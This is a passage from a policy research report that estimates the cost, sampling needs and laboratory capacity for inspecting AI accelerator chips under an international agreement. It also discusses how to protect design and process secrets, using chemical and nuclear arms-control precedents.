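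The averages are a poor guide to AI accelerators because only 174 of more than 12,000 analysis jobs in 2019–21 involved a process of 14 nm or below, 75 of them at 7 nm or below.

Cellixsoft prices its work by estimating the standard amount of work in each step, multiplying by a unit price, and adjusting for the customer and the difficulty. The summary of its 2025 annual report (芯愿景, *年度报告摘要*) shows a net profit of 128 million yuan on revenue of 248 million, though some of that revenue came from designing chips and licensing software. A nonprofit treaty laboratory could charge less for the same work, but outside China it would probably pay higher wages.

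### The largest jobs

By 2022, Cellixsoft had analysed chips with up to 3.5 billion transistors and chips with up to 17 metal layers. It completed its first analysis of a 5 nm chip in 2021. Its software handles image sets of about four terabytes. The fifteen-layer accelerator die described earlier would produce about 4,200 terabytes of images, roughly a thousand times as much.

Labour also grows with the size of the chip. Cellixsoft says its software does most of the work on a chip with a million gates. On a chip with more than 100 million gates, dozens of engineers, sometimes over a hundred, often have to work at once. Several departments extract the same netlist separately and compare the results, which catches mistakes but adds to the work.

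The company counts four transistors as one gate. By that count, each processor die in Nvidia's B200 has 26 billion gates, 260 times as many as the 100-million-gate chip. If staff numbers grew in proportion, the job would take up to 26,000 engineers, but the real number would be much lower because an accelerator repeats the same circuit blocks many times. No laboratory has published an extraction that would support a better estimate.

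### A cost model

The cost of analysing one sample is roughly

cost = instrument hours × hourly rate + labour hours × hourly wage + dies destroyed × price per die.

Instrument prices help set the hourly rate. Cellixsoft paid $730,000 for a focused ion beam microscope and $330,000 to $770,000 for each electron microscope. Its etching machines cost $78,000 to $230,000 each and its optical microscopes $40,000 to $68,000 each. The 17 main machines it lists cost $5.2 million in total. Their book values show that the company writes them off over about ten years.

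The estimates below assume a price of $1 million for each large instrument, since a treaty laboratory would want newer models. Spread over ten years, that is $100,000 a year. Annual upkeep, also assumed to be 10% of the price, brings the total to $200,000 a year. An instrument that runs for 2,000 hours a year with an operator present costs $100 an hour. An SEM that scans unattended day and night, for 8,000 hours a year, costs $25 an hour. A laboratory that rented time at a university microscope centre would pay the centre's fee instead.

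The other inputs are also assumptions:

- An infrared microscope for photographing dies costs $100,000, or $10 an hour.
- Labour costs $100 an hour, or $165,000 for a working year of 1,650 hours. This would cover the salary of an inspector at the IAEA or the OPCW, plus overheads.
- A wafer costs $20,000, or about $300 for each of 65 large dies.
- An hour on an Nvidia H100, for the software that reads the images, costs $2.

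The table applies these rates to a bare die from a fab.

| | Die photograph | Cross-section | Full extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments | $30 | $2,000 | $1.4 million |
| Computing | Negligible | Negligible | $8.2 million |
| Labour | $600 | $4,000 | $0.4 million to $207 million |
| Dies | $300 | None, if the laboratory cuts the photographed die | $2,700 |
| **Total** | **$930** | **$6,000** | **$10 million to $216 million** |
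| Turnaround | One or two days | One or two weeks | Eight months to several years |
| Slowest step | Comparing the image and recording the result | Cutting and thinning the slices | Scanning the lowest layers, or correcting errors |

A die photograph takes about three hours at the microscope and six hours of staff time. The staff clean the die, photograph it through the back, measure it and compare it with the declared product, and a second analyst checks the result. The microscope is idle for much of the day while staff do the other steps.

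The estimate for the two slices of a cross-section includes ten hours on the focused ion beam, six on the TEM and four on the SEM. It also includes about 40 hours of staff time, mostly for operating the instruments, measuring the images and writing the report. A cross-section costs $6,000, more than twice as much as Cellixsoft's average process analysis. The difference seems reasonable because many of Cellixsoft's jobs were simpler and its wages were probably lower.

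### Why full extraction costs so much more

The two labour figures for full extraction follow from the error counts calculated earlier. If software misreads one feature in a million, the corrections cost about $0.3 million. At the best published error rate for wires, they cost $207 million. Neither estimate includes the labour cost of working out what the circuit does.

The computing estimate uses the speed of SAMSEM, the segmentation program described earlier, which would need about four million H100 hours to process all the layers. A simpler program could cut this time by more than half, but it might make more mistakes, which people would have to correct.

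Scanning is the slowest step at the low error rate, and the eight-month turnaround depends on ten SEMs scanning different dies at the same time. The extra dies would add little to the cost at $300 each.

Cellixsoft's prices allow a rough check. If its largest job, with 3.5 billion transistors, cost as much as one of customer F's analyses, and the price rises in proportion to transistor count, analyzing a die with 104 billion transistors would cost about $22 million, near the bottom of the range. This is weak evidence, because the prospectus does not connect the price with the largest chip, and customer F bought a process analysis, not a netlist.

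### Extracting one block

An agreement that relies on a security block inside the chip would need an intermediate analysis. For a block of 1 mm², the laboratory would still have to strip fifteen layers, but only over a small area. The estimate includes 450 hours on the delayering tools and 75 hours of scanning. Staff would spend about 4,000 hours: 600 preparing the layers, 2,600 correcting errors at the published rate, and 800 working out what the block does. Including computing and nine dies, the total cost is about $460,000.

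This is about twice what Apex paid on average for a circuit analysis. At one error per million features, correction would take a few hours and the cost would fall to about $200,000. A block extraction would probably take four to six months, because a team of ten can divide up the corrections but has to expose the layers in order.

### How many samples an agreement would need

By the formula used earlier, 299 random samples give a 95% chance of including at least one from a run that makes up 1% of a fab's output. The inspectors should choose 299 different wafers and take one die from each. All the dies on a wafer normally carry the same product, so 299 dies from five wafers would be little better than five samples. The inspectors must also sample from everything the fab makes, because a state that was cheating would hide accelerators under another product's name.

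A fab that processes 20,000 wafers a month makes 240,000 a year, and at 65 accelerator dies per wafer, 1% of them could hold 156,000 dies. A run of that size would still have a 5% chance of escaping detection. Huawei's two million Ascend dies would have been easier to catch because they would fill about 31,000 wafers. If TSMC had made them over two years at a fab of this size, they would have been over 6% of its output, and even 59 random wafers would have had a 98% chance of including at least one with Ascend dies. The photograph would have shown an AI processor, but inspectors would have needed an Ascend die for comparison to connect it with Huawei.

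The laboratory load also depends on how often inspectors visit. If they spread 299 samples over a year, they take about 75 each quarter. A run that made up 1% of one quarter's output would have only a 53% chance of being in that quarter's sample. To raise that chance to 95%, inspectors need to take 299 samples each quarter.

### Three levels of inspection

*CRESS* lists the die photograph and the cross-section as separate results that a laboratory obtains before delayering. An inspectorate can therefore stop after either one and continue only if it has a reason to. In the scheme below, the inspectorate photographs every sample, cuts a cross-section from one in twenty and extracts one small block per fab each year. Nobody knows how many fabs an agreement would cover, so the three cases are only illustrative.

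| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabs | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Inspections per fab each year | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Die photographs | 897 | 11,960 | 107,640 |
| Cross-sections | 45 | 598 | 5,382 |
| Block extractions | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Laboratory staff | 12 | 82 | 595 |
| Infrared microscopes | 2 | 18 | 162 |
| Focused ion beams | 1 | 3 | 27 |
| TEMs | 1 | 2 | 17 |
| SEMs | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Delayering machines | 1 | 3 | 7 |
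| Annual cost | $2.5 million | $19 million | $146 million |

The costs cover laboratory work and silicon, but not travel, secure buildings or the inspectors who collect the samples. The staff numbers are calculated as if everyone were always busy. But samples arrive in batches, so a laboratory with no spare capacity would build up a queue. With staff busy 70% of the time, the middle case would need about 117 people. Inspecting the fabs in different weeks would also shorten the queue.

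Analysing every sample in more depth would cost far more. In the middle case, cross-sectioning every die would add $68 million a year and 275 people. A full extraction of every die would cost about $120 billion a year even at the lower estimate.

Cutting only one die in twenty weakens the check on the manufacturing process. It gives 15 cross-sections per inspection, enough for a 96% chance of finding a forbidden process that accounts for a fifth of the output, but only a 14% chance if it accounts for 1%. The low chance at 1% matters less because a fab has to tune many machines to introduce a new process, and a state is unlikely to do that for a few wafers. Inspectors should also cut any die whose photograph matches no declared product. If this happened with one photograph in a hundred, the middle case would need 120 more cross-sections, costing $0.7 million.

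The block extractions can show whether a security block that the state has declared is on the chip and connected as designed, but one die per fab is too small a sample for finding a few altered chips.

### Could existing laboratories do the work?

Cellixsoft completed 4,446 analysis jobs in 2021. It lists eight electron microscopes and one focused ion beam microscope among its main machines. If each ran for 2,000 hours a year, the average job took about four hours of instrument time, or about 16 hours if they ran almost continuously. Most of its jobs were therefore small, like most of the work in the scheme above.

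The low case would add fewer than 1,000 jobs a year, and one company of this size could probably take it on. The middle case would add nearly three times as many jobs as Cellixsoft did, though 95% of the added jobs would be photographs. It would cost $19 million, about two thirds of what Cellixsoft earned from analysis in 2021.

TechInsights had more than 200 reverse engineers, according to an article it sponsored in Raconteur, a British business publication. The article is undated but describes the 5 nm iPhone chip as the latest, so the figure is probably a few years old. The middle case would need 82 people, about 40% of that number, and TechInsights already has customers who need its engineers. The high case would need almost three times as many people as the company had.

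New laboratories would have to compete for a small pool of specialists. Cellixsoft names only a few companies that do this work in China. Raconteur quotes TechInsights' chief technology officer, Jason Abt, who expects fewer organisations to be able to reverse engineer chips by themselves, though he has a commercial reason to say so. Karadağ and colleagues also report that practical work is concentrated in national security and supply-chain checks because it needs expensive equipment and skilled staff. Some of the best capacity may therefore be in government laboratories that publish little.

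Cross-sections are the easiest part to buy. Cellixsoft pays outside laboratories to prepare TEM samples and describes the market for this service as competitive. Staff could learn fairly quickly to take the photographs, using cheap microscopes. The capacity to delayer a large, advanced die over its whole area is much scarcer, but the scheme does not need it because it extracts only small blocks.

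Laboratories in some countries could have trouble getting equipment. Cellixsoft buys its main instruments from foreign makers such as Oxford, Zeiss and Leica, and warns investors that trade restrictions could make advanced machines harder to get. If an agreement placed a laboratory in China, the parties might have to exempt its microscopes from export controls so that both sides could examine the same wafers with equally good equipment.

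### Which assumptions matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time in the middle case, which costs $19 million a year.

| Assumption | Cheaper choice | Dearer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the samples | Bare dies from the fab, as above: $19 million | Finished accelerators at $30,000 each: $390 million |
| Smallest share of output to detect | 5%: $8 million | 0.1%: $152 million |
| Inspections per fab each year | 1: $8 million | 12: $49 million |
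| Full extractions each year | None, as above: $19 million | One: $29 million to $236 million |
| Share of dies cut in cross-section | 1%: $16 million | 20%: $30 million |
| Staff time per photograph | 2 hours: $15 million | 12 hours: $26 million |
| Laboratories repeating each cross-section | One, as above: $19 million | Three: $26 million |
| Instrument rates | Half: $18 million | Double: $21 million |

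The destroyed accelerators cost more than all the laboratory work, so inspectors would do better to take most of their samples at the fab and open finished packages only when they suspect that a chip came from another fab.

The size of the smallest violation the parties want to detect matters almost as much. Detecting a run that makes up 0.1% of output takes ten times as many samples as detecting one that makes up 1%. Negotiators could reduce the load by setting the limit in chips instead of percentages. If a violation mattered only above 150,000 accelerators a year, a small fab would have to divert a large share of its output to reach that number, and inspectors could detect the diversion with fewer samples.

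Doubling the price of every instrument would raise the annual cost by only about $2 million, because people do most of the work. Better software for comparing and recording images would therefore save more money than better microscopes.

### Automation and multi-beam microscopes

In the middle case, staff spend about 72,000 hours a year photographing and checking the dies. Suppose a machine loaded the dies, took the infrared images and compared each with the declared product, cutting staff time from six hours per die to one. The laboratory would save $6 million a year and need about 46 people instead of 82. Staff would still have to sign for each die, deal with images that the software could not match, and regularly slip in dies from other products to test whether the software detected them.

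Segmentation software that reduced errors to one per million features would save about 2,600 hours per block extraction, or 16 people's work over ten blocks. Training the software on images from earlier inspections would achieve part of this saving.

Multi-beam SEMs would not help with the photographs or cross-sections, and would help little with small blocks. They matter for full extraction, but their 4 nm pixels are too coarse for the lowest layers. If a future model could use 1 nm pixels and still record three terabytes an hour, it would scan the lowest eight layers in about 56 days, compared with more than six years for one single-beam SEM. This would save at most $1.4 million, because a single-beam SEM that runs day and night is cheap.

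Faster microscopes alone would not make full extraction routine, because computing would become the slowest step. A thousand H100s running SAMSEM would need nearly six months to process one die, and people would then have to correct the results. At the lower estimate of $10 million, one full extraction costs as much as photographing nearly 11,000 more dies, which would almost double the number of random samples in the middle case.

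## Protecting design and process secrets

Governments and chip companies may refuse an inspection they can easily afford, because the images that expose a violation also expose trade secrets. A finished accelerator contains the secrets of at least three companies.

| Image | What it gives away | Who usually owns the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared photograph of a die | Number, size and arrangement of the blocks; amount of on-chip memory | Chip designer |
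| Cross-section | Pitches, film thicknesses, materials, signs of the patterning method | Foundry |
| Lowest layers at full resolution | Shapes of the standard cells and on-chip memory cells | Foundry, or a company that licenses cell designs |
| All layers | The whole layout and, with enough work, the netlist | Chip designer |
| Cut through an HBM stack | Thickness of each die, density of the vertical connections, bonding method | Memory maker |

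The state that hosts an inspection often does not own these secrets. TSMC's fabs in Taiwan make chips for American designers, and the finished accelerators usually contain Korean memory. If inspectors take bare dies from the fab, they avoid the memory maker's secrets but still see the designer's and the foundry's.

Universities face the same problem when they want to publish chip images. Karadağ and colleagues say universities can legally do this only if both the design and the process design kit (the files that describe a foundry's process to designers) are open-source.

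A die reveals much less about how the fab made it than about its design. Temperatures, gas mixtures and machine settings leave few traces visible under a microscope. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes installing cameras in fabs and interviewing employees, which would bring inspectors closer to those recipes than laboratory analysis could.

### Chips on sale and chips still in the fab

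Anyone who buys a chip can take it apart, and competitors do. TechInsights identified SMIC's N+3 process soon after Huawei's phone went on sale. Secrecy therefore matters most for unreleased products and unfinished wafers.

American law makes a similar distinction. The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act covers mask works, the series of images that define a chip's layers. The text in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Protection of Semiconductor Chip Products* lets only the owner reproduce a mask work "by optical, electronic, or any other means", which seems to include photographing it with an SEM. But the Act lets anyone reproduce a mask work solely to teach, analyse or evaluate its techniques, its circuitry or the organisation of its components. They may then use what they learn in an original chip. Counting compute blocks to check a quota looks like evaluating the organisation of components, though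 a treaty could remove any doubt. Japan, the European Union and other jurisdictions have similar laws, according to Torrance and James.

The Act does little for a company worried about inspections at a fab. It does not protect processes, so a foundry cannot use it to keep its gate pitch secret. A half-finished wafer can carry a protected mask work, because the Act's definition of a chip includes intermediate forms. But protection lasts ten years and begins only when the owner registers the mask work or first sells the chip, so a product that is both unregistered and unreleased has none.

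Trade-secret law covers some of what the Act leaves out. GovInfo's published definition requires the owner to take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must be valuable because others cannot readily find it out by proper means. The U.S. Code (2021) excludes reverse engineering from "improper means" but includes theft, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy. An inspector who received an unreleased wafer in confidence and passed the images to a chip company would breach such a duty. According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual*, it is no defense that reverse engineering could have revealed the same secret. These rules may not protect a company from a foreign inspector, however, because treaties often give inspectors legal immunity.

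Export controls could block inspections. American rules cover technical data as well as goods, and treat showing controlled data to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. Detailed measurements of an unreleased process might count as controlled data. China's ban on sending data to TechInsights would likewise block inspection of samples from Chinese fabs. An agreement would have to exempt the inspectorate's samples, images and software from such rules.

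### Managed access at chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention has to balance inspection and secrecy in a similar way, since its inspectors visit commercial plants and may have to enter military sites. It uses managed access, in which the inspectors and the host negotiate what the inspectors may see. The rules are most detailed for challenge inspections, which one state requests because it suspects another of cheating. The text on the OPCW's website allows the host to:

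- remove sensitive papers, cover sensitive equipment and log off computers;
- limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present;
- ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings instead of entering all of them;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain areas.

The host must still give as much access as it can and may not use these rights to hide a violation. If it covers an object, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the object is irrelevant, for instance by lifting part of the cover. Inspectors should start with the least intrusive procedure and may not keep material that proves irrelevant.

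Much of this would work for chips. The staged scheme described earlier starts with the least intrusive step, a die photograph. A host could keep a security block out of the images, as it might cover a machine, and either show the block at low resolution or point to the same block in a chip already on sale.

The rule on samples is harder to apply to chips. A chemist can test for listed substances and ignore everything else in the sample, but there is no list of forbidden shapes on a chip, so a laboratory has to look at the circuitry to decide what kind of chip it is. Andersson Sundén and colleagues make a similar point about AI, noting that sarin has no civilian use but a single cluster of processors can train both medical models and cyberweapons.

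The Convention's time limits are also too short for chip analysis. A challenge inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it. Photographing and checking 299 dies, at six hours of staff time each, would need more than 20 people on duty around the clock for all 84 hours, and a cross-section takes one or two weeks. At many commercial plants, inspectors can send a sample to an outside laboratory only with the host's consent. A chip agreement would need to settle the terms for outside analysis in advance, or a state with something to hide could refuse it.

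States also have little experience with these rules in serious disputes. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that nobody requests a challenge inspection when the suspected violator has a powerful patron. Britain and Norway have run several managed access exercises since 2007 to practise admitting inspectors to highly sensitive facilities (UK-Norway Initiative, 2012). In a 2008 visit to mock-up facilities in Norway, Britain, which has nuclear weapons, played an inspecting state without them, according to the UK government (2010).

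### A laboratory at the fab

Analysing dies at the fab would keep the silicon and the images on the host's territory. Torrance and James say that every fab already has equipment for process control and failure analysis, so the host might need to buy little new equipment.

A laboratory run by the host would be the easiest place to cheat. The host could swap the die on its way to the microscope, or program the microscope to show stored images of a different chip. Inspectors could prevent a swap by carrying the die themselves and photographing the nicks and scratches along its sawn edge, which differ from die to die. They could test the microscope with a die the host had never seen. The treaty could also require the host to supply two identical microscopes, and the inspectors could draw lots to decide which to use and which to take apart.

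Inspectors would still learn whatever appeared on the screen, and they might see part of the fab on the way in. Working in a building outside the gate would keep them from seeing the fab. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe a precedent from the Intermediate Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

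### Coarser images and limited windows

Inspectors can also agree to take lower-resolution images. With pixels 10 µm wide, an image of an 800 mm² die has eight million pixels. On SMIC's N+3 process, each pixel would cover about 2,500 of the smallest logic cells, so the image would reveal nothing about the cell library or the pitches. A compute block 1 mm wide would still be visible, at 100 pixels across.

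The optics should limit the image resolution, because software that blurs an image has to receive the sharp one first. An infrared microscope with an ordinary lens in air cannot separate features much less than half a micrometre apart, so an inspector could not use it to resolve the individual cells of a modern chip.

Inspectors would still learn the floor plan of an unreleased accelerator, from which a rival would know how many compute blocks to expect. The host could hide any difference smaller than a pixel, such as a few altered cells or a different manufacturing process.

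Small windows at full resolution protect the floor plan but reveal more about the foundry. A 20 µm window on N+3 would probably show many of the shapes in the cell library. Hosts would also want to exclude some areas. A host that could exclude 10% of the die could make any change there, and no number of windows elsewhere would reveal it. This hardly matters for a production limit, since a substituted product would also differ over much of the other 90%, but it is a serious problem if the excluded area is the security block that inspectors came to check.

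### A jointly run laboratory

If staff from both sides operated the instruments together, neither could easily alter an image. The inspected state's staff could still scratch or contaminate a die and call it an accident, so the laboratory would need spare dies. A joint laboratory makes deception hardest but protects secrets least, since every analyst can remember what was on the screen. It would suit chips that are already on sale.

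States could reduce the risk of leaks by controlling who works in the analysis lab. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, every state receives the names, nationalities and qualifications of proposed inspectors and has 30 days to accept each one in writing. A challenge inspection team may not include nationals of either the accusing or the accused state. That rule would be difficult to apply to chips, because few countries have experts in the newest manufacturing processes, and those countries would probably be the ones inspecting each other.

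### Reporting only a match

The most protective arrangement hides the images from everyone. In nuclear arms control, an information barrier is a device that takes a measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only a pass or a fail, according to a British and Norwegian paper published by the United Nations (2010). A similar device for chips would photograph a sample and a reference die in a sealed cabinet and report only whether they matched.

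*Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) requires a method to accept genuine objects, reject hoaxes and reveal no secrets. Accepting genuine chips is hard because nobody could look at a mismatched image and recognise dust. If dust spoils one window in a hundred, as assumed earlier, the chance of a false alarm would fall from 45% to about 0.3% if the software reported a mismatch only when at least four of 59 windows differed. It would still almost always detect a product that differs over a fifth of its area, but would detect one that differs over a twentieth only about half the time.

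Even yes-or-no answers can reveal secrets if inspectors choose the questions. For example, if they know that the gate pitch is between 40 and 72 nm and can ask whether it is below any value they name, five answers would narrow it to a 1 nm range. The agreement should therefore fix the questions and the reference dies before inspections begin.

A false reference would defeat the barrier, just as it would defeat a laboratory's own comparison. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) makes the same point about warheads. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests taking the reference from a randomly chosen missile during a surprise visit, because a state that relies on its deterrent will have put real warheads on its missiles.

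Inspectors could similarly pick an accelerator at random from a busy data centre, but this would prove less. Unlike a fake warhead, which doesn't explode, an accelerator with a hidden function can calculate as well as one without it.

Both sides must also trust the barrier. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that a barrier moves the problem from the inspected object to the barrier's electronics, where either side could hide something. They say that current techniques cannot rule out undeclared logic among millions of transistors at a scale of about 50 nm. They therefore built a barrier from about 500 simple components, each large enough to X-ray or take apart, with no firmware or programmable parts.

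Kowitt and colleagues' device fires neutrons at an object, counts those that arrive within agreed time windows and shows the total on a row of lights. Only 15 components handle the detector's raw signal. In a test, the device distinguished highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a genuine warhead part, from depleted uranium. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam was meant to keep the counts from revealing the object's design. The researchers have not worked out how to certify the components or check the detector, its power supply and its cables.

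Comparing images takes far more computation than counting neutrons. Kowitt and colleagues mention a proposal to use computers from the 1980s, whose chips have features large enough to check. If such a computer ran a million instructions per second and needed ten for each pixel, it could compare a 20 µm window at 1 nm per pixel in just over an hour, and 59 windows in under three days. A whole layer of an 800 mm² die would take about 250 years. Aligning the images would add to these times. The microscope also contains modern electronics that would need checking.

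*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes a non-electronic method for confirming that two objects are identical without revealing their shape or composition. The host loads the detectors beforehand with the inverse of the expected image, so a genuine object produces a uniform result. Nobody seems to have demonstrated anything similar for chips. The same approach would require aligning two SEM images to within a few nanometres, because a larger error would leave the outlines of the wires visible and reveal the layout.

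Designing the barrier together would help build trust. Britain and Norway began doing this in 2007, according to the UK government, aiming for a simple, fairly cheap device that could identify radioactive sources. A chip inspectorate could start with something equally modest, such as a barrier that shows whether a declared gate pitch is correct.

### Destroying the remains and the images

After an analysis, a host will want the remains and the images destroyed. A half-stripped die still contains its lower layers, which another laboratory could analyze.

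Destroying everything immediately would help a host that later disputed the finding, because the evidence would be gone. It also wouldn't erase what analysts remember or any copies they made secretly. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's more careful procedure for reports, the host sees a draft within 20 days and can identify confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The inspectorate considers the host's requests but decides what to remove, and it keeps the detailed evidence under safeguards.

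A chip inspectorate could encrypt the images and split the key among the host, the inspectorate and a neutral state. Any two could then open the images, so the host could not block a review by withholding its part of the key. The host might still bribe someone to copy an image before encryption. The inspectorate could also store spare dies from the same wafer under seals from both sides. After the deadline for disputes, all three parties would watch the destruction of the images and the silicon.

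### Whether secrecy rules out inspection

The history of nuclear arms control gives reason for pessimism. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* says that fear of leaks has kept states from using warhead authentication for more than fifty years. According to Kowitt and colleagues, American and Soviet treaties concentrated on dismantling missiles and bombers partly because of this difficulty. Governments also guard chipmaking. The United States restricts exports to slow China's progress in advanced chips, so it would hesitate to let Chinese inspectors cut open an unreleased Nvidia die. Every arrangement that protects such secrets also makes it harder for inspectors to detect cheating.

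Unlike warheads, chips are sold, and once customers have an accelerator, a rival can learn most of what an inspector would. Inspectors can also answer most of the questions that a production limit raises with a coarse photograph and a small cross-section. For unreleased products, they could take dies at the fab, photograph them coarsely and seal them until the product went on sale. They would then do the detailed analysis some months late, which is acceptable if the quota covers a whole year. The seals would need an expiry date, or a state could delay the analysis indefinitely by never selling the chip.

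Baker finds that states have accepted comparable risks before. Nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The two countries began inspecting intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, and the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. Chip inspections could similarly begin with accelerators already on sale.

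An agreement could also vary its methods from site to site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would do this at data centres, partly according to their national security sensitivity. If checks could not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Under a similar rule for fabs, a company that refused closer inspection would have to stop making advanced processors.

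This reply is convincing for limits on how many chips a state makes and which process it uses, but much weaker for security blocks. Inspectors need full-resolution images of the circuitry that the designer most wants to hide, and a block's appearance in a chip on sale does not show that its design is trustworthy. Until someone demonstrates a match-only system for chips, a few analysts whom both sides accept would have to see the circuit.
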